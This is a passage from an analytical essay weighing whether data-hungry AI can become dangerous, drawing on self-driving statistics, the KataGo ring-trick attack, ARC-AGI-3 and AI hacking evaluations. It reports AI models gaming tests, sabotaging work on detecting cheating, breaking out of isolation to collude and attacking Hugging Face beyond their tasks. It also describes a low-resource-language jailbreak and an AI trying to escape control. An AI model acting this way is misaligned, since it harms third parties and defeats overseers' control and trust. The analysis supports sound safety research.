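Developers also try to simulate the missing examples. Trial and error on real roads is too dangerous, as MIT Technology Review's *The technique that taught AI to play Go* (2019) points out, so cars have to learn from crashes in a simulator. In February 2026 Waymo announced a model, based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that generates camera and laser-scanner data for scenes its cars have rarely or never met, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. According to GENCI, the French national supercomputing agency, simulators still struggle to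 capture the diversity of the real world. They also help only with situations that someone thinks of or that the generator happens to produce, which may leave out ones that are hard to anticipate, such as a pickup towed backwards at an angle.

### Why proving safety takes data too

Even a car that could handle every situation would have to drive a very long way before its crash record proved it. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND worked out how far in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a car's death rate per mile is λ and deaths occur independently, the chance of none in N miles is e^(−λN). To show with 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as the average, N must be large enough that a car with the average death rate would have no more than a 5% chance of getting that far without a death:

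e^(−λN) = 0.05, so λN = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

N ≈ 3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years.

Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are close to this distance, but they include at least one death. Tucson.com's *Data* describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. RAND's figure for human drivers counts deaths regardless of fault, and a single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. The human figure also includes motorways and country roads, so it is a poor standard for a city taxi.

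Measuring the death rate is harder than showing that it is below a limit. An estimate accurate to within 20% needs about 96 deaths, because 1.96/√96 is 0.2. At the human death rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 42 years at 4 million miles a week. By then the company would have replaced the software many times, so the early miles would be evidence about software no longer in use.

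Researchers therefore compare less severe crashes, which happen more often. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) notes that the distance needed also shrinks as the difference between the two crash rates grows.

### The crash record

Waymo researchers have published two peer-reviewed comparisons of the company's driverless cars with human drivers. The first, from 2024, covered 7.1 million driverless miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes per mile than for human drivers, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). The second, from 2025, covered 56.7 million miles. It found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*.

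The researchers count all crashes, regardless of who caused them. They take the human crash rates from police reports and traffic estimates for the same areas, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. They also raise the human injury figures, because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

Waymo now applies the same method to all its driverless miles in five metropolitan areas. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that up to June 2026 Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Their rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 95% lower. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate of injury crashes would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower.

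The improvement varies by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, where human drivers would have had about 404. In rear-end crashes, which the car in front can do less to prevent, Waymo's cars had 73 injury crashes compared with an expected 139, according to data up to March 2026 on Waymo's safety site.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) objects that Waymo's mileage is tiny next to the three trillion miles Americans drive each year. This matters little for the comparison, because almost all the statistical uncertainty comes from the smaller group. In an example on Waymo's site, based on Waymo's earlier record of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, adding human-driven miles beyond about 100 million barely changes the margin of error.

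The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) handled unreported crashes differently. Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contact, so the researchers read the descriptions of 736 incidents and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Waymo had 64 of these reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places.

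IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where there were few crashes to count, it was 4% higher. Waymo's own analysis gives a 90% reduction for San Francisco, but only for injury crashes and over a longer period. The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often overall looks solid, but the size of the reduction depends a good deal on which crashes are counted.

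A study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), found 92% fewer insurance claims for injuries than for all drivers and 90% fewer than for people driving the newest cars. The second comparison is evidence against the view of critics cited by Infobae, who say that comparing new cars full of sensors with the average human-driven car mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking.

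The average driver is still an easy standard in one respect, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so Waymo's cars can't be compared with them directly. The results also apply only to city streets that Waymo has mapped, in places with little or no snow. Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse deaths separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*.

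### School buses, a power cut and roadworks

Infobae reports that Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that such totals can understate the unusual cases. Several recent incidents support him. Drivers in the United States generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. A person learning to drive needs to hear this rule only once. In 2025, school districts in Austin and Atlanta filmed Waymo cars passing stopped buses, sometimes after stopping first. Waymo updated its software by 17 November and issued a formal recall covering more than 3,000 cars in December.

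The update did not end the problem. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Austin had counted 23 violations and Atlanta nine by late January 2026. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times) reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began to investigate in November whether the update had worked, because most of the violations had happened after it. Waymo says that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March.

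None of the violations led to a collision, and Waymo's chief safety officer says its cars safely navigate thousands of school bus encounters a week. The failures were therefore a small share of the total, but stopped school buses are not rare. The cars probably had trouble with particular combinations of lights, stop arms and positions, though a person who knew the rule would not need examples of each one. In December, Waymo met the Austin district to review data on different light patterns, according to *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026).

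When a Waymo car's software is uncertain, it can send a query to a person in a remote centre, who gives advice but does not steer. In February 2026 Waymo said that about 70 of these assistants were on duty at any time, for about 3,000 cars. On 12 January, a car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the bus too, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

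Remote help works best when cars run into trouble one at a time. In December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights at once. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation first. So many requests arrived together that answers were slow, and cars stood still and blocked traffic. In May 2026, Waymo also paused its freeway service to improve how its cars behave around construction sites.

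Other rare situations have gone better. In January 2026, a child ran into the road from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. A Waymo car braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6 before hitting her, and she had minor injuries. Waymo estimates from its own model that an attentive driver would have hit her at 14 miles an hour.

### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla has much more driving data than Waymo, because its customers' cars supply it. Tesla relies on cameras, whereas Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) states that several types of sensor are indispensable. In January 2026 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, estimated that safe unsupervised driving would take about 10 billion miles of training data, because of the long tail of rare situations.

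When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, every car had an employee on board to intervene. Jacobs counts nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles between July and November, or one every 55,000 miles, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*. The article compares this with one every 200,000 miles for human drivers, after allowing for unreported crashes. But Tesla had to report minor contact that people might not count as a crash, so the comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Tesla's remote staff can also drive the cars, and two crashes happened while they were doing so, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

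In July 2026 Tesla said it had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision and with no "notable" incidents (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Even if "notable" includes every injury crash, this is weak evidence of safety. At the human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, an average driver would have 1.4 over that distance on average, and a 24% chance of having none.

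Tesla began carrying passengers in its two-seat Cybercab in September 2026 and had reported eight Cybercab crashes by mid-November. According to Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần*, four involved cars with no driver, all at under five miles an hour, and no one was injured. The other four involved test cars with a person supervising, one at 53 miles an hour on a Philadelphia highway. Tesla withheld its descriptions of the four supervised crashes, so outsiders cannot tell what went wrong.

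Waymo had driven about 700 times as many miles without supervision as Tesla by mid-2026, despite having far less data from real roads. Sensors, maps, simulation and the choice of streets evidently mattered as well as the amount of road data.

### What driving implies for the sceptical argument

Driving gives sceptics reasonable grounds to doubt that data-hungry AI will become dangerously capable. After 17 years and billions of real and simulated miles, the best system still needs remote helpers, avoids some roads and has had trouble with a rule that children know. Most jobs offer much less data than driving. Boston University's *Cars that learn how to drive themselves by watching other cars* quotes the engineer Eshed Ohn-Bar, who calls even billions of miles a drop in an ocean of real-world events.

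But Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) also relayed LeCun's view that the best systems were less reliable than people despite all the data they were trained on. Waymo's crash record now contradicts this within its service areas, at least for the average driver. A system that needs huge amounts of data became competent at a physical task among unpredictable people, even though it learned far less efficiently than a teenager does. Rare situations delayed this but did not prevent it, and they still limit where the cars can go.

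Self-driving taxis took a long time to arrive partly because they have to be so reliable. By 2010 Google's cars had driven 140,000 miles with occasional human help. If the failure rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, as the chance of meeting a new kind of situation is when a = 2, then reducing failures from one trip in two to one in a million takes 250 billion times as much data. Most of that data is needed for the last improvements in reliability, which some harmful uses of AI don't require.

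A car that fails on 1% of trips is useless as a taxi, because a service with 500,000 rides a week would have 5,000 failures a week. A program that breaks into 1% of the computers it attacks can be very useful to a criminal, who will probably succeed within a few hundred attempts. The taxi company has to deal with whatever happens on the road, while the attacker can look for a target that resembles the program's training data. Whoever defends those computers, like the taxi company, must handle almost every case correctly.

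The attacker's advantage depends on being able to fail without consequences. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, and each failure has a probability d of getting the attacker caught, the chance of succeeding before being caught is

s / (s + (1 − s)d)

With s at 1%, the chance of eventual success is 50% if d is also 1%, but only 9% if d is 10%. Someone planning a coup, or an AI trying to escape its developer's control unnoticed, may get only one attempt, and would then need to be about as reliable as a self-driving car. The slow progress of self-driving cars is therefore a better guide to harms of that kind than to crimes that a machine can attempt thousands of times.

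## Whether inefficient learning means weak generalisation

A self-driving car that has trouble with rare situations may only need more driving data, or it may have failed to learn something that people pick up from a few examples. On one view, data-hungry AI differs from an efficient learner only in how many examples it needs, so a developer who supplies enough of them gets an equally good system. Another view is that the AI needs so many examples because it fails to learn what they have in common, so it will keep failing on cases unlike its training data.

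### Inside and outside the training distribution

A learning curve can't settle whether inefficient learning means weak generalisation, because it normally measures error on new cases from the training distribution. For example, a program that memorises the sum of every pair of two-digit numbers reaches zero error once it has trained on all 8,100 pairs (90 × 90). A child who has learned to carry digits needs far fewer examples and can also add three-digit numbers, which the program can't do however much more it trains on two-digit sums.

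The same thing can happen to any of the three inefficient learners described at the start. For example, the one with a larger k (a floor of 1% and k = 10,000) might rely on a shortcut that gives the wrong answer in 40% of cases outside the training distribution.

| Training examples | Error inside the distribution | Error if 5% of cases come from outside | Error if all cases do |
|---|---|---|---|
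| 1 million | 2% | 3.9% | 40% |
| 100 million | 1.01% | 2.96% | 40% |
| Unlimited | 1% | 2.95% | 40% |

A smaller b or a higher floor would not change the last column. Whether a learner is efficient or slow, it could rely on the same shortcut or learn the general rule.

Developers can respond by adding three-digit sums to the training data, so that it covers these cases too. Patel thinks most progress in AI has come from broadening the training data in this way. The view that inefficient learners just need more data is therefore right wherever someone can foresee which kinds of case matter and get examples of them. The disagreement is about cases that nobody foresaw or that an opponent picks.

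### The case for a common cause

François Chollet, an AI researcher who co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, defined intelligence in 2019 as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He argued that skill at a particular task is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can produce it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It also claims that reasoning models can automate a field only if their training covered its knowledge and answers can be checked exactly, whereas human reasoning is not limited by knowledge of a field. This seems to overstate the difference, since people also reason better about subjects they know.

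By Chollet's definition, an inefficient learner is less intelligent, however skilled it becomes. It doesn't follow that such a learner will fail at any particular task, and the damage done by a program that empties bank accounts doesn't depend on whether the program counts as intelligent.

Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview with Patel that models generalise dramatically worse than people, and called this the most fundamental problem. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. He would expect the second to have the better career, and thinks models are like the first, only more so. In his view, this helps to explain why models do so well on tests but, in ordinary use, introduce a second bug while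 fixing the first, then bring back the first when the user points out the second. He gave examples and impressions rather than measurements, and was talking about the models of 2025.

Forethought suspects that weak sample efficiency and weak generalisation are linked, because both make AI perform poorly in fields with little data. The two do not have to go together, but one cause could produce both. Suppose a field contains a million kinds of case. If each example teaches a learner about 1,000 kinds, then 1,000 well-chosen examples cover the field. If each teaches it about only ten, the learner needs 100,000 examples and is also less likely to cope with a kind that the developer left out.

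The opposing argument is that people need few examples because of what they already know. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* cites a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, who disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise ladders, keys or monsters. People finished the original game in under two minutes but needed more than 20 when the main visual cues were hidden. In a smaller related game, removing most of these cues hardly affected a reinforcement learning program, which had not relied on them. If prior knowledge explains most of the gap, broad training might supply that knowledge, and the learning method itself would not be deeply deficient.

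Byrnes replies that the brain still does better than AI when both have the same experience. He says no known learning algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years watching videos, reading and exploring virtual worlds, then learn to drive in 30 hours. He argues that companies would have used such an algorithm if it existed, because that would have been much easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. The post's author disagrees. Nobody has tried training a much larger version of an existing game-playing program on about two years of varied real driving, but the author gives a 60% chance that it could learn to drive as well as a person.

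### Superhuman Go programs that lose to a simple trick

The best experiment on whether great skill can coexist with poor generalisation comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. They trained another program solely to beat a frozen copy of it. The attacking program could test how KataGo's network responded to any position, but it had no access to the network's weights and had to follow the normal rules.

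The first attacker was trained with only 0.13% as much computation as KataGo, yet it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. After the researchers added a rule against early passing, the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

Researchers trained a new attacker against a patched version of KataGo, a Go-playing AI, using about 14% as much computation as it took to train KataGo. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring.

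| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (patched) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 simulated lines (patched) | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million (unpatched) | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million (unpatched) | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it simulates 4,096 lines per move. Search helped, but it was not a practical defence, because simulating 10 million lines takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

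The attacker loses to amateurs at Go. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the ring trick by studying its games. Without a computer's help, he then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have since used the trick against several other strong programs.

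A program can have such a weakness and still be strong on average, because training weights each kind of position by how often it occurs. Suppose one kind occurs in one game in a million and the program always loses from it. This raises its average loss rate by only 0.0001 percentage points, so training has little to correct. But an opponent who can steer every game into that kind of position raises the loss rate to 100%.

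The result supports the deficit view, since people learn from far fewer games that a ring of stones can be captured like any other group. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. But the comparison is slightly unfair because KataGo, unlike a person, never learned from its defeats while the attacker practised against it.

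KataGo is also evidence against a very close link between inefficient learning and weak generalisation. Its developer made it several orders of magnitude more efficient, in both data and computation, than earlier programs such as ELF OpenGo, yet people can beat both programs with the ring trick. Some of the efficiency gain came from features of the game that the developer programmed in by hand, so a gain from better learning might have affected this weakness differently.

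In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its practice games to start from ring positions. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new network that used very little search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, increasing its total training computation by about half, and it won 47% of 400 games against the new network when the network simulated 4,096 lines per move. They think that much more defensive training might eventually make attacks require too much computation.

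Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences: training on hand-built ring positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three programs, mostly with other versions of the ring trick. The programs had apparently learned to handle the versions they had seen without learning the general principle.

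### New games without instructions

Language models now do much better in some unfamiliar games than one might expect from the Go results. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of turn-based puzzles on a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by experiment what each action does and what counts as winning. The private games used for official scores were designed to differ from the public examples.

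Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. For each level, h is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, and a is the number the AI used. *VISTA* (2026), a paper about a system for playing these games, gives the official formula as

level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

If h is 10, an AI that takes 20 actions scores 25% and one that takes 50 scores 4%. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels have more weight. Only actions that affect the game count, so thinking longer before each one doesn't lower the score. The benchmark therefore measures how much experience of a new game a trained system needs, not how much computation it uses.

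The best model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives a best score of 0.37% under the stricter human baseline that the foundation first used, which was the second-best of ten players. The test stops an AI after five times the human number of actions, so any completed level earns at least 4%. With a total of 0.5%, Opus 4.6 must have left at least seven eighths of the levels unfinished, counted by weight, so it mostly failed to work out the games rather than solving them slowly.

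In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects the model to the game and controls what it can remember. It scored 99.9% on a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in a run with those features, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. The foundation found that once a leading model works out how a game operates, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected AI to need much more exploration than people, even in games it solved.

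### What the harness dispute is about

OpenAI had objected to the standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. OpenAI changed two settings so that its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning and summarised old material, and Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

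Chollet considers general-purpose settings fair if every customer can use them and testers report them clearly, but he rejects harnesses built for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. One such harness, built at Duke University, raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. Much of the understanding behind the 97.1% score evidently came from the harness's designers.

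TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair way to measure progress is to compare Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. The higher score is at least as relevant to judging danger, because people who use a model for long tasks will normally let it remember its own reasoning. A person would also struggle to learn a new game if they forgot every thought between moves.

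The human standard of 100% means that at least two people could finish each game, not that a typical person finishes all of them. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. The private games are harder, so this figure can't be compared directly with Astra's 62.7%.

Special preparation could also have helped. Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour codes for an earlier ARC test without being told what the test was, so the foundation suspected that its training had included many similar tasks. A developer could similarly generate millions of games that resemble ARC-AGI-3. The differences between the public and private games make such preparation harder, but outsiders can't rule it out because they can't inspect Astra's training data.

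Even with these doubts, Astra is strong evidence that a model can need trillions of training examples and still learn some new tasks quickly, such as by working out an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the benchmark has no human opponents who change their methods after losing. TNW reports that Astra only matched its predecessor on a broad index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and did worse on some tasks, such as banking support.

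### What carries over from reinforcement learning

Another way to test the deficit view is to train a model on one task and measure whether it improves at others. Absolute Zero, the system that set its own programming exercises, improved at mathematics without practising it. Other experiments have had more mixed results.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained models on a card game in which the player combines the values of four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning raised success under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while imitating worked solutions lowered it to 3.4%. The gap between the two methods was much larger in a navigation task that replaced compass directions with "left" and "right". Success there rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with reinforcement learning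 and fell to 1.3% with imitation. Both tests made only small changes to familiar tasks, and the gain in the card game was modest.

For larger changes, the results depend on how far the new task is from the old one. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 20 models with extra training in reasoning. Most of those that had become good at mathematics improved little on other tasks. When the researchers trained one model on mathematics alone, reinforcement learning transferred better to other tasks than imitation did. It also changed the model's internal workings less, so part of its advantage may be that the model lost less of its earlier ability.

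Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Breaking Barriers*. Reinforcement learning brought large gains on tasks like those in training, but the gains transferred inconsistently and could disappear in fields that needed a different kind of reasoning. All three experiments used open models much weaker than Astra, so the results may understate how well the best systems can now transfer what they learn.

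### Weak generalisation as protection and as a hazard

If the deficit view is right about opponents who adapt, people have some protection from an AI that tries to overpower them. Military commanders and security teams change their methods after a defeat, so they might find something like the ring trick.

But the defenders may not find a weakness in time. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it, yet Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these flaws before they did. Suppose an AI wins 99% of its encounters until the defenders discover a flaw, and 10% afterwards. If they take 100 encounters to discover it, the AI will have won about 99. The discovery might still save them in a long war, but it would come too late in a war decided by the first ten encounters.

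Weak generalisation can also make a capable system dangerous when nobody intends harm. KataGo's confidence stayed high while it was losing, so a supervisor who relied on that confidence would have had no warning. Wang and colleagues point out that similar failures in automated trading or self-driving cars could be disastrous.

The risk is greater if a program's skill carries over to a new situation but the intended goal does not. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program still avoided obstacles and monsters skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level because it had learned to go right. A program that had lost its skill in the new levels would have been less of a problem, because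 it would not have got far.

Safety training can fail in the same way. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated harmful requests into languages with little text on the internet, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 complied with 79% of the requests in at least one of these languages, compared with under 1% in English. Its ability to answer carried over to those languages much better than its training to refuse.

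Better generalisation would not automatically remove the hazard, because unwanted behaviour can generalise too. Researchers at Anthropic (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write a program to detect such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

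A sceptic who counts on AI failing in unfamiliar situations therefore has to show that the skills needed to cause harm will fail there. If the safeguards fail but those skills don't, the system becomes more dangerous. Developers can't easily find out in advance which will fail, because their tests cover only the situations they thought to include.

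## Computer hacking as a test of the argument

If the sceptical argument is right, AI systems that need huge amounts of data will not acquire dangerous skills. Hacking is the best field for checking this because testers have measured AI models' hacking skills since 2023.

Computer hacking suits AI that needs huge amounts of data unusually well. The internet contains a vast amount of code, along with manuals, bug reports and articles by security researchers explaining how they broke into systems. Practice on virtual computers is inexpensive, and a program can check the result, as it can in mathematics. In the usual exercise, called capture the flag, the attacker has to retrieve a piece of secret text.

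Developers don't publish how much hacking practice their models get, so outsiders can't tell how efficiently the models learned it. But these models were trained with the data-hungry methods the sceptic has in mind.

### A simulated company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps across many machines, and AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. Capture-the-flag exercises, by contrast, mostly test one skill at a time.

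Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and the model was still making progress as it approached that limit.

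In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 successes for the earlier version. With so few attempts, the increase could be luck, but the newer version also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had never finished.

Both simulations were easy targets. In each, the models started with access to a network that had deliberate weaknesses, no active defenders and no defensive software. Setting off alarms had no consequences. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access.

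### How quickly the skill has grown

AISI also measures the longest hacking tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, where a task's length is the time a human expert would need. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete tasks of about 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months for the best models. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. The length would grow about 2.8-fold in a year at the slower rate and 5.9-fold at the faster one.

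Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, each rated at eight hours or more, on every attempt, so the tasks were too easy to measure the limit of its ability. AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. The evidence for rapid improvement is good, but these limitations make the exact rate uncertain.

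### A network with better defences

AISI then spent five months building a harder simulation, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. It had automatic protection against attacks, stronger access controls and no way in built on purpose. A model started without login details and had to gain administrative control of the fictional company's research systems. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had done so in every completed attempt.

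| Simulated network | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

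If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. Its median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

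The models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulations. Nobody had planted a route through the network, so the models could not have remembered one from their training data. This is evidence that their skill carries over to new networks, at least within a field that their training probably covered well.

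The test still left out much of what protects a real company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services, and some Windows protections were off because they did not work well in the simulation. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The results therefore show little about whether the models could have got in from outside.

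AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A larger budget, better software around the model or human guidance might improve the results. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns against treating the findings as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports. But he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, according to Help Net Security.

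A developer's safeguards also protect people only from models the developer controls. Anyone who has a model's weights can try to train its refusals away. AISI found that one open model was 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at hacking. The gap was 6 to 10 months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's hacking skill during 2027.

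### OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI has its own rules, the Preparedness Framework, for deciding when a model's abilities call for stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the level it calls Critical. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had reached it, the first model to do so. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can do either of the following:

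- find previously unknown flaws of all levels of severity in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working ways to exploit them, without human help
- devise new attack strategies against well-protected targets and carry them out from start to finish, given only a general goal

Astra got a perfect score on a test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that some of the answers might have been in the training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and it used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert assessments, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

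The rating is OpenAI's judgement of its own product, but some outside evidence supports it. Constantin reports that AISI considers the Zero Energy results consistent with a Critical rating for both Astra models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, compares Astra with Sol on real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, Elite, so a Critical model can still fail against difficult targets.

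### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills on other tasks and had not asked them to attack Hugging Face. Astra was not involved.

Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

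Mistakes in the test gave many of the agents impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to cheat. METR concluded that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. The agents recognised that the attack went beyond their assigned tasks. They also achieved things together that none could have done alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

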